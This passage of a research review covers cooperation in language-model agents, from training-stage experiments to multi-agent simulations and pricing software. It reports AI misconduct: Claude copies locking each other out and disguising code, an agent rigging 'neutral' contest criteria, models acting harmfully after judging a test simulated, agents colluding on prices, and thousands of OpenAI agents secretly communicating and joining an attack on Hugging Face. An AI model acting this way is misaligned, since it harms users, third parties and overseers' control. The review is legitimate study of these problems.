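The documents about aligned AI had a large effect, even on scenarios they did not cover. All four models then went through identical supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on ordinary text scored 34% and the one given documents about aligned AI scored 9%, a gap of 25 points, down from 36 in the base models. Adding the documents only during midtraining, the last tenth of the base model's training, gave most of the benefit.

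Post-training also reversed the order of two models' misalignment scores, so that the model trained on text about misaligned AI scored lower than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target. Developers therefore can't assume that a change in pretraining data will have an effect in the same direction after post-training.

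The error bars show variation across eight versions of the prompt, not across repeated training runs, each of which takes about 20,000 GPU-hours. A 36-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise from 45% to 51% could be.

The experiment measured alignment, not cooperation between agents. The models answered one question at a time, with no co-player. An aligned agent might even defect if it faithfully serves its owner at the expense of other owners' agents. The experiment showed that a small share of the pretraining data can change behavior in a way that survives later training, but this supports the claim about cooperation only by analogy. A direct test would add documents about reciprocating agents to the pretraining data and then have the models play repeated games.

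### The memory curse

Research on the later stages of training does measure cooperation, and it began with the finding that models often cooperate less when they can see more of a game's history. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had copies of seven models play four games for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the models could see. Cooperation stayed at 95% or more in 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game, however much history the models saw, but fell as the history grew in the other 18. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, for example, cooperated in 92% of its moves in the prisoner's dilemma when it saw two past rounds and in 21% when it saw 80.

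The researchers call this decline the memory curse, and their experiments suggest it comes from the record's content rather than its length. In a trust game, they kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced all except the last two with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. Asking models to reason in writing often made the decline worse. In one game with 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when it answered directly, but only 7% of the time when it had to reason first.

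### Which stage of training makes it worse

*CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by a largely overlapping team, compares how strong the memory curse is at different stages of training. It covers three released versions from each of seven model lineages: the base model, the model after SFT, and the model after further preference or reward training. The 21 models have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

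Copies of each model played seven social dilemmas for 200 rounds, with five runs for each of 84 payoff settings. They saw either the last two rounds or the last 40. The prompt put the chance of another round at 99% and instructed them to aim for long-run points. Averaged over the six games in which players choose between two actions, extending the visible history from two rounds to 40 changed cooperation as follows.

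| Stage | Average change in cooperation | Lineages in which it fell |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −1.2 points | 2 of 7 |
| After SFT | −8.1 points | 7 of 7 |
| After preference or reward training | −10.9 points | 7 of 7 |

Most of the increase in the memory curse had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, when the decline was 6.9 points larger than in the base models. This estimate is uncertain because it comes from only seven lineages, and the published average and spread imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 13.7 points. Preference or reward training added a further 2.8 points, which could be chance.

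The trained models also cooperated less overall. The next table shows average cooperation with 40 visible rounds in the five games where all players have the same role.

| Game | Cooperative choice | Base | After SFT | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Pay into a pool that benefits everyone | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Shared resource | Take less | 65% | 31% | 23% |
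| Donation | Pay a cost to benefit two others | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Pay for something everyone gets if anyone pays | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance | Join a project that needs enough members | 87% | 76% | 78% |

In the public-goods and donation games, the cooperation rate determines how many points the group earns, so the trained models also earned less on average. Less cooperation does not necessarily reduce earnings in the volunteer's dilemma, where one volunteer is enough and any others give up points for no benefit. In the seventh game, the traveler's dilemma, the trained models cooperated more than the base models. Each player claims an amount, and whoever claims less gets a bonus at the other's expense, so players have an incentive to undercut each other. On a scale of 0 to 100, where higher claims are more cooperative, the average claim was 40 in base models, 67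 after SFT and 62 after the last stage.

The base models' high cooperation rates may partly reflect near-random choice. A model that chose between two labels almost at random would cooperate about half the time and respond little to payoffs or history. The base models came close to this in the donation game, where they cooperated 54% of the time whether full cooperation returned 2.4 times or only 1.1 times what each player gave. Their play in the volunteer's dilemma and the assurance game was clearly not random. Still, training may have made the models respond more to the game, which could explain part of the apparent loss of cooperation.

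### Why one-shot tests can mislead

A model that cooperates more in a single decision may cooperate less in a repeated game. In one-shot public-goods games, models that had finished preference or reward training contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In repeated play, they contributed 0.8 points less often. In the volunteer's dilemma, they cooperated 2.7 points more often in one-shot games but 7.3 points less often in repeated play, and this difference fell in all seven model lineages. Results in other games were less consistent.

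A small calculation shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose each of two models plays a copy of itself and responds only to the copy's last move.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates in the first round | 90% | 80% |
| Cooperates after the co-player cooperated (p) | 95% | 90% |
| Cooperates after the co-player defected (q) | 5% | 30% |
| Long-run cooperation | 50% | 75% |

If a share s of moves are cooperative in one round, the share in the next is ps + q(1 − s), which settles at q/(1 − p + q). Model A cooperates more than model B for the first five rounds and less from the sixth round on. Model A looks better in a one-shot test, but because it rarely cooperates after a defection, each defection leads to a long series of others. Liu and colleagues propose this kind of feedback as a possible cause of the amplified memory curse, but have not established that it is.

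They also gave SFT models and fully trained models the same saved records from public-goods games. When the models were told that the game would probably continue, seeing the records reduced contributions by 16 points in the SFT models and 22 in the fully trained ones. When they were told that it was the last round, the reductions were 16 and 12 points. A purely self-interested player would contribute nothing in the last round, whatever had happened before, so the models were evidently reacting to past behavior, not just calculating how to influence future behavior.

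### Why the comparison does not isolate a cause

*CoopShift* compares models that were already released. Between a base model and its SFT version, the developer changes the training data, the conversation format and the amount of training together, and these changes differ between lineages. Separating their effects would require several controlled training runs from the same base model, like those Tice and colleagues ran for pretraining. Self-play adds another difficulty, because replacing the model also replaces its partner, which changes the history both respond to.

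One lineage of models, Nemotron-Cascade, was released at seven stages of training. A longer history reduced cooperation more in all six later versions than in the base model. But a late stage of reinforcement learning for following instructions raised cooperation in both one-shot and repeated games. Further training can therefore raise the level of cooperation without removing the memory curse.

In the earlier paper, Liu and colleagues intervened more directly. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, which had shown the memory curse in all four games, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences from the public-goods game. With 80 visible rounds, cooperation changed as follows.

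| Game | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods (used in training) | 50% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85% | 100% |
| Trust game | 35% | 100% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 17% | 96% |

The effect carried over to three games that were not in the training data and used different labels for the cooperative move. But although the researchers chose the training examples for their reasoning rather than their final action, 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Training a second model on examples that end in cooperation just as often but don't look ahead could help separate the two explanations. Near-perfect cooperation between copies of the model also doesn't show that it can resist exploitation. In the traveler's dilemma, 12–25% of runs still collapsed into undercutting at some intermediate history lengths.

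### Rewarding models for results in games

Reinforcement learning lets researchers train a model directly on the outcome of a social dilemma. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* adapts M-FOS, described earlier, to the two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. An ordinary learner updates after every 20-round game, and the shaper updates after every five games. The shaper's prompt includes a running count of past outcomes so it can track how the co-player is changing. In the baseline, two ordinary learners play each other.

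| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with payoffs altered for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper left its co-player with a payoff far below the 1 that each player gets when both defect. Both players did well only in an altered game where mutual cooperation was already the shaper's best outcome. The designer had built in the shaper's cooperation by changing the shaper's payoffs, but the co-player's cooperation was emergent because its payoffs stayed the same.

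The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but the shaper then cooperated while the co-player defected. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player rewarded with the sum gets 5 for cooperating with a defector and only 2 for defecting too, so it keeps cooperating and its co-player can safely exploit it.

These shapers also succeeded against co-players that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. But the researchers trained a new shaper for each co-player, so the experiment doesn't show that a shaper can handle a co-player it wasn't trained against.

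In a more thorough test, Piche and colleagues first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with ordinary reinforcement learning in self-play, and all of them became greedy. The researchers disguised the prisoner's dilemma by removing its name and calling the moves A and B. In this game, the models at first earned more than greedy players would, but they lost that advantage during training. Any cooperative habits they had from earlier training did not prevent this.

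Advantage Alignment changes how much credit each action receives. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than expected. If A₁ and A₂ are the two agents' advantages from agent 1's current action, agent 1 strengthens that action in proportion to

A₁ + βγA₂ × (discounted sum of agent 1's earlier advantages),

where β sets the weight of the added term and γ is a discount factor. Suppose a generous offer costs agent 1 one point and gains agent 2 four, and βγ is 1. If agent 1's earlier advantages sum to 0.5, the offer gets a credit of −1 + 4 × 0.5 = 1 and becomes more likely. If they sum to −0.5, the credit is −3 and the offer becomes less likely.

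The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, Trust-and-Split, and a game without messages in which they divided hats, books and balls that each valued differently. The method also has agents play about half their games against earlier versions of themselves, and its credit calculation compares games that share the same random events. The ablations, with three seeds each, gave these average rewards.

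| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Dividing items | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111 | 41 |
| Without the Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83 | 29 |
| Without earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 83 | 42 |
| Without comparing matched games | 2.96 | 108 | 27 |

Two greedy agents earn about 1, 83 and 28 in these games, so the added term was necessary in all three. Meeting earlier versions of itself did not make an ordinary learner cooperate. This need not contradict Weis and colleagues' finding that varied partners are enough for cooperation, because an agent's own past versions are a far narrower group than randomly drawn policies. Nobody has yet shown whether a diverse pool of partners would work for language models.

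The trained agents then faced partners they had not trained with. When dividing items with an agent that always claimed everything, they earned 82 and it earned 86.5. An unconditional cooperator earned 68 against the same agent. The trained agents also took advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 134 while the cooperators earned 103.

In the hardest test, the researchers froze a trained agent and trained a new learner against it in Trust-and-Split. The new learner failed to exploit it and learned to cooperate. When the fixed opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model not trained on the game, a new learner began to exploit it after about 50 updates. In some games the learner claimed that scissors beat rock, which would make the coins worth more to it, and the larger model accepted this. The same happened with GPT-5 Nano, in a single run. Both models ran with low reasoning effort,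 so they might have done better with more. The comparison is still good evidence that the method teaches resistance to exploitation, at least in the game used for training.

Advantage Alignment requires access to each agent's rewards during training, which separate owners may not want to share. It also needs tuning, and the researchers used a different β for each game. When β was too large, agents could increase the added term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. An engineering problem may partly explain the failed seeds reported earlier. In those runs, the probabilities used to generate text drifted away from those used in training, and the agents began to break the required format.

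Rewards based only on final results can also give models too little information to learn from. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Yu and Li (2026) trained models on games with hidden roles. Rewarding only wins and losses did not reliably improve their play. The models improved more when training also rewarded them for reading and influencing other players. Part of that training was among players on the same side, so the results are better evidence about teamwork than about social dilemmas.

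### Differences between developers and versions

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models played similarly in games that reward competition, coordination or thinking several steps ahead. For example, the standard deviation of coordination scores was only 6% of their average. But cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

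These two extremes come from different test designs. GPT-5 Nano was one of 16 mostly cheaper models that played each other as well as fixed strategies. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of nine frontier models that played only fixed strategies, once per combination. How often a reciprocating model cooperates depends on its opponents, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. The stated numbers of trials are also inconsistent, since the first design alone has more trials than the total given for the whole dataset.

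Conditional rates are a better basis for comparison. After a co-player cooperated, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time. After a co-player defected, they cooperated 1.0% and 4.5% of the time, respectively. The gap between the models is therefore real, though its exact size is uncertain.

In the larger design, cooperation also changed so much between versions that an estimate for one language model may not hold for the next release. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. In Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% in 2.5 and 56.8% in 3. Averages can also hide differences in when models cooperate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth of ten rounds but never in the tenth, when its co-player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated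 57% of the time in the last round.

Affonso explains the pattern by arguing that all models learn similar strategic skills from similar pretraining text, while each developer's alignment training gives its models a different attitude to cooperation. The data don't test this explanation, because developers also differ in pretraining data, model size and much else that they don't publish. Affonso acknowledges that observational data cannot identify the cause. *CoopShift* gives the explanation some support, because cooperation changed a great deal between a base model and its post-trained versions. Tice and colleagues' results count against it, because differences in pretraining data made their models behave differently despite identical post-training.

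### Looking for a cause inside the model

If researchers could find the internal processes that make a model cooperate, they could check whether training had changed them. They usually look for such processes by steering, which means altering a model's internal activity while it runs and observing whether its choices change. Several recent papers apply steering to games.

*Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) breaks a model's activity down into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Steering a single feature changed the average probability of defection by 28 percentage points. But some of the features that affected defection had no obvious connection to it, including ones for "green" and "blue".

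*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) examines a direction in a model's internal activity that changes how it plays the prisoner's dilemma. The further the researchers pushed along this direction, the more likely the model was to cooperate. The same push changed play in a stag hunt, which uses different words for the moves, so the direction doesn't just represent the word "defect". But it moved the model towards hunting hare, the safe choice whose payoff doesn't depend on the other player, whereas a general tendency to cooperate should have moved it towards hunting stag. In matching pennies, where players gain nothing by cooperating, the push gave the researchers no control over the model's play.

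*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) tests altruism in a similar way, by changing features and checking whether the model divides resources differently. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) extends steering to strategies in games.

Steering shows that a feature can affect a finished model's choices, but not which stage of training produced it. Researchers could test whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) weakens cooperation through a particular feature by comparing that feature before and after SFT, then reversing the change inside the trained model to see whether cooperation returns. Comparing the behavior of released models cannot show this.

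## Experiments on groups of language-model agents

Most organisations that use language-model agents cannot retrain them, but they can often set the rules under which the agents interact. Several experiments change these rules, the agents' partners or their instructions to see how much cooperation is possible without further training.

### Four mechanisms for sustaining cooperation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of rules, called cooperation mechanisms. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. They played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public-goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times.

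In single rounds without any mechanism, the recent models almost always defected. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half of the time, though in the public-goods game it cooperated in only about 20% of its moves.

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A player therefore gains one point by defecting against a cooperator, and a single round shows how each mechanism can offset that gain.

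- Repetition. The same agents play again with a probability of 80% after each round, and they see the last three rounds. An agent that exploits its co-player gains 1 point now. If the co-player then defects for good, the agent loses 1 point in every later round, and on average there are four of those.
- Reputation. Each agent meets a new co-player every round and sees that co-player's record. Suppose the record shows that Agent 10 defected against Agent 9, which had cooperated. This looks like exploitation, but it may have been a punishment if Agent 9 had exploited others before. A basic version of the mechanism shows only Agent 10's own rounds, and a fuller version adds Agent 9's history.
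- Mediation. An agent can let a mediator choose its move by a rule that everyone knows. Suppose the mediator cooperates if both agents delegate and defects if only one does. If the co-player delegates, an agent gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by playing for itself. If the co-player doesn't delegate, delegating has the same result as defecting. An agent therefore never loses by delegating.
- Contract. The agents can agree on payments that depend on their moves. Suppose both sign a contract under which a defector pays the other player 2 points. Exploiting a cooperator then brings 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 for cooperating. An agent that cooperates with a defector gets 0 + 2 = 2, more than the 1 it would get by defecting as well. If both cooperate, neither pays anything.

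For mediation and contracts, the agents wrote the proposals themselves and voted on them. They then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or sign the winning contract.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that self-interested agents can sustain full cooperation under all four mechanisms. For repetition and the fuller version of reputation, this requires a high enough chance of another round. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so the proof does not establish what real models will do. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, with universal defection counted as 0% and universal cooperation as 100%.

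| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation, fuller records | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Reputation, basic records | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 69% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

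Contracts and mediation did best on average, though repetition beat both in the trust game. Part of the gap between contracts and mediation arose because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to a mediator when delegating would have benefited them.

A contract removes the dilemma, according to the test applied earlier to added rewards. The example contract lowers both greed and fear from 1 to −1. But the agents chose the terms and signed for their own benefit, so the designer supplied only the enforcement. Enforcement is still demanding when the agents have different owners, because somebody has to observe every move and be able to collect the payments.

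Contracts can also leave a signatory worse off. In the public-goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 it would have received if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that each player gets when everyone cooperates. The total payoff alone would not have shown Claude's loss. These averages varied a lot between the three repeats.

The weak results for reputation are harder to explain. Part of the problem was the first round, when there were no records yet. In the public-goods game and the traveler's dilemma, all the models except Gemini's free-rode or undercut each other 50–100% of the time, so their records were bad from the start. The models also cooperated less with a co-player that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. And they did worse with fuller records, even though these should in theory help them tell punishment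 from exploitation. This resembles the memory curse described earlier.

Tewolde and colleagues also report that reputation tended to work better when another round was less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts. The evidence is thin. With the fuller records, average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma were 1.47, 1.36 and 1.41 when the chance of another round was 70%, 80% and 90%, respectively.

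Owners may replace agents that earn little, so Tewolde and colleagues applied replicator dynamics to a population of the six models. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the population ended up with at least 99% of the possible gain. Without any of these mechanisms, its share fell from 7% to 2%. Selection by earnings therefore favored cooperation when the rules rewarded it. But the calculation only changes the proportions of these six models, and an owner could build a new agent to exploit the mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues leave such agents to future work.

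### Agents that read each other's programs

Agents can also make credible promises by showing one another how they will decide. In an open-source game, each player submits a computer program, and each program receives the other's code before it chooses a move. Suppose a program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two agents that submit this program get 3 each, even in a single round. If one agent submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the agent that switched gets at most 1. Neither agent can gain by switching alone, so the pair of programs is a program equilibrium.

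This example is fragile because renaming a single variable would make two equally cooperative programs defect against each other. To cooperate with programs written differently, an agent has to work out what their code will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this ability in language models using 239 programs from a library of iterated prisoner's dilemma strategies. Models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a co-player that always cooperated. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names masked, and 84% with every name in the code scrambled. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

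The researchers then had pairs of agents write programs for the iterated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. After each ten-round match, each agent could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. Each pairing played ten series of ten matches. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive where it helped.

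The agents instructed to deceive attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. This is encouraging, because deception might have been expected to work well against an opponent that must write its strategy as code. The agents instructed to avoid exploitation were the main users of direct imitation and relied heavily on countermeasures.

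The experiment is weaker evidence that readable code causes cooperation. Every agent in the comparison could read its opponent's code, so comparing agents with different instructions shows only the effect of the instructions. Isolating the effect of reading the code requires the same agents to play with the code hidden. Both players also ran on the same model, Kimi K2, so no deceiver was much better at writing code than its opponent was at reading it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier experiment in which reinforcement-learning agents did not reach cooperative equilibria even when they were transparent to each other.

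The method also works only if the submitted program makes the decisions. A language model that negotiates directly has no short program to submit, and describing its intentions does not bind it to follow them.

### Unfamiliar partners and situations

In these experiments the agents knew the payoffs and were given a list of possible moves. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in situations where they had to work out for themselves what cooperation would mean. Concordia is a text-based simulator in which a game master, also run by a language model, decides what happens when agents act.

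The results come from a 2024 contest with 25 teams. All the agents used Gemma 2, a Google model with nine billion parameters, and the teams wrote only the surrounding code, which could give the model a memory or a way to do calculations. There were five kinds of situation:

- friends agreeing on a pub;
- merchants haggling over prices;
- workers deciding whether to strike;
- villages negotiating an alliance against raiders;
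- contestants playing social dilemmas on a reality show.

The teams developed their agents on public examples. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 new scenarios with partners the teams hadn't seen. In some scenarios most of the players were copies of the agent being tested, which showed whether the copies could keep cooperating with a few outsiders present. In others the agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the other players' habits.

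The average agent scored 0.43 on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in a scenario and 1 is the highest. Scores varied greatly, and the average approached 0.9 in one scenario. Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline called the rational agent. Expected scores were 10–20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior. The organisers labelled the scenarios with these skills before the contest began, so the results couldn't have influenced the labels.

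Several participants reported that their agents scored much higher on the public examples than in the final test. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been overfitted, or tuned too closely to the examples. If so, success with familiar partners is a poor guide to success with strangers, whom agents usually meet once they are in use. The size of the problem today is unknown, because Gemma 2 sometimes failed to produce relevant text and much stronger models have appeared since.

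### Copies with conflicting instructions

Agents that work for different people may receive conflicting instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment on such a conflict. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite a program on a shared machine, but each copy's instructions named a different programming language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model it tested.

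With every model, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups.

- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent gave up.
- Truce: all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict, for example by standing down.
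- No settlement.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some Mythos 5 runs, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and negotiating. The truces were also not always fair. In several runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favor Rust. The losing agents then abandoned the tasks their users had assigned them. A truce is probably better for everyone than an endless fight over a broken program, but a user whose agent conceded might not consider it cooperation.

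The difference is too large to be luck over 120 runs per model, and it cannot come from the task, which was the same for all the models. Capable agents with incompatible instructions therefore do not always fight to the end. Technical skill does not guarantee peace, though, since according to Anthropic the Mythos models often used theirs to lock the other agents out before settling.

Several explanations remain. Anthropic suspects that successful models think more about what the other agents want, and are more willing to stop and ask a human. Another of its experiments supports the first idea. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong choice, and the decisive facts were spread among individual members. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups of other models.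 A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the other models' weakness was in sharing and weighing information. Because the members shared a goal, the result suggests that Mythos 5 is better at dealing with other agents in general, not only at ending fights.

Anthropic may also have trained Mythos 5 to cooperate. A LessWrong post about the study, also titled *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, raises this possibility. The experiment cannot show whether this happened because, like *CoopShift*, it compares released models that differ in many ways at once.

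Another possibility is that Mythos 5 recognised the situation as a test. After several Claude models had attacked real organisations during security evaluations, Anthropic recreated one of the incidents in a simulation and ran it with two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Both still took harmful actions at times, but only after stating that their environment was simulated. In the experiment with conflicting instructions, believing that the situation was simulated might make agents either more reckless or more careful to look good. Comparing runs in which the agents mentioned a test with runs in which they didn't could begin to show which, though a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

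Finally, each agent dealt only with copies of itself. Three copies that all tend to propose a truce will easily agree on one. The same agent might fare much worse with another developer's model that keeps fighting, or with an agent that accepts the truce and then breaks it. Experiments with mixed groups would show whether Mythos 5 can also make peace with agents unlike itself.

### Telling coordination from coincidence

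Copies of a model can act alike without responding to one another. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build a game together, 18 of 30 gave their branch of the code the same name. In an iterated prisoner's dilemma with messages, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could process a limited number of jobs. Without any other way to coordinate, each agent found the same selfish tactic of flooding it with requests. One run had 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs.

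Agents that behave similarly can also appear to have an agreement. Anthropic had three to eight agents set prices in a simulated market, each trying to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. The messages are direct evidence of collusion, but matching prices alone are less clear evidence, because agents with the same costs and way of reasoning could arrive at the same price independently.

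Christoph Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, uses shuffled data to check for false signs of collective behavior. Randomly reassigning each round's moves among the agents keeps the group's total the same but removes any stable roles. If a measure of the division of labor is just as high after the shuffle, the agents did not have lasting roles.

The researcher shuffles the timing by sliding each agent's record forwards or backwards by a different number of rounds. This preserves each agent's own habits, but its moves no longer line up with those of the others. Suppose two agents each cooperate in 90% of rounds. If they ignore each other, both will cooperate in about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of rounds. If mutual cooperation occurs in 90% of rounds instead, the agents always defect in the same rounds, and sliding one record should lower the figure to about 81%. If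 the figure is 81% to begin with, sliding will change it little. The high rate of mutual cooperation then reflects two cooperative habits, with no sign that either agent responds to the other.

An effect can disappear when the timing changes even if the agents did not influence each other. Two copies of a model may both defect in round 20 because each independently predicts that the game is about to end, and shifting one agent's record in time would remove this match as well. A further test compares the records of two agents from different runs, keeping the round numbers the same. If their defections still coincide, the agents cannot have influenced each other, because they were in separate runs.

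### One run per model

Shuffling requires data from only one run, but it cannot show whether another run would have turned out the same way. A company that sells agent software ran the Emergence World simulations in May and September 2026, with one run per model. A single run shows only that a group of agents built on that model can behave a certain way under those conditions.

Suppose that half of all simulated societies collapse, whichever model runs them. If two models were each tested once, one society would collapse and the other survive half the time. An observer might then credit the training of the surviving society's model, even though it had no effect on the risk of collapse.

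Adding more agents or more simulated days wouldn't solve this, because all the events in one society share the same history. An early theft could lead to retaliation, then new rules, and finally hundreds of hostile acts. Counting those acts as independent observations would make the evidence look far stronger than it is. To compare the models, the company would have to run each society many times from the same starting conditions and publish every outcome.

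## Observation of agents in use

The experiments described so far were designed to study cooperation. Cooperation has also appeared where nobody was trying to produce it, among pricing programs at German petrol stations and among AI agents taking a security test at OpenAI. These cases have real stakes, but researchers can't rerun them with one factor removed.

### Pricing software

Competing sellers face a social dilemma. Each gains by undercutting the others, but all earn more if they all keep prices high. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learners set prices in a standard economic model of such a market. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. This held when sellers differed in costs or demand, when the number of sellers changed, and under several kinds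 of uncertainty.

The programs punished price cuts for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices. Without this pattern, the high prices could mean that the programs had not learned to undercut each other. This reciprocity resembles the Pavlov strategy that Q-learners reach in the proofs described earlier.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for a similar effect in Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations used it, so they inferred this from structural breaks, which are dates when a station's pricing behavior changed abruptly. About 30% of stations had breaks in several measures within the same four weeks, mostly in mid-2017.

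Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy the software when local competition is already changing. The researchers therefore used adoption by a station's headquarters as an instrument, something that makes the station more likely to adopt but should not affect its profits in any other way. A headquarters that buys software for a whole chain is probably not reacting to events in one town.

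Assad and colleagues measured how pricing software affected petrol stations' margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices. They reported in 2021 that margins rose only at stations that had competitors. In their 2020 working paper, they also compared markets with exactly two stations. Margins didn't change if only one station adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did.

These comparisons suggest that the increase in margins depends on how the two stations' prices respond to each other. If the software raised margins by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too. If it just set higher prices, one adopter should have been enough to raise the market's average.

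Drivers pay for this cooperation. If the margin starts at 10 cents per litre, a 28% increase adds 2.8 cents per litre, or €1.40 to fill a 50-litre tank.

Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, discuss the possibility of collusion among "spokes", the firms that adopt the same software. In such an arrangement the supplier acts as the hub. The cooperation would then come from the supplier's design, and the programs would not have to learn it. Other explanations are also compatible with the rise in margins:

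- The software may follow a fixed rule of quickly matching any price cut. If both stations use such a rule, neither gains customers by cutting its price, even if the programs learn nothing.
- A head office that buys pricing software may change its pricing policy at the same time. The instrument can't separate the two changes.
- A structural break shows that pricing changed but not why. If two station managers agreed to stop competing, their prices might change in a way that looks like both adopting the software. Random errors in identifying adopters would be less of a problem, since they would tend to hide an effect.

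Clark and Ershov conclude that adoption "may have softened competition", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. The study is good evidence that competition changed when both stations adopted the software, but weaker evidence that the programs learned to collude. It also compares the software with whatever the stations used before, so it can't show whether a different learning rule or different training would have changed the result.

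### The July 2026 incident

The evidence of cooperation at OpenAI is direct, because investigators could read the agents' messages. In July 2026 the company launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone, on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behaviour for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of those 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face mentioned earlier.

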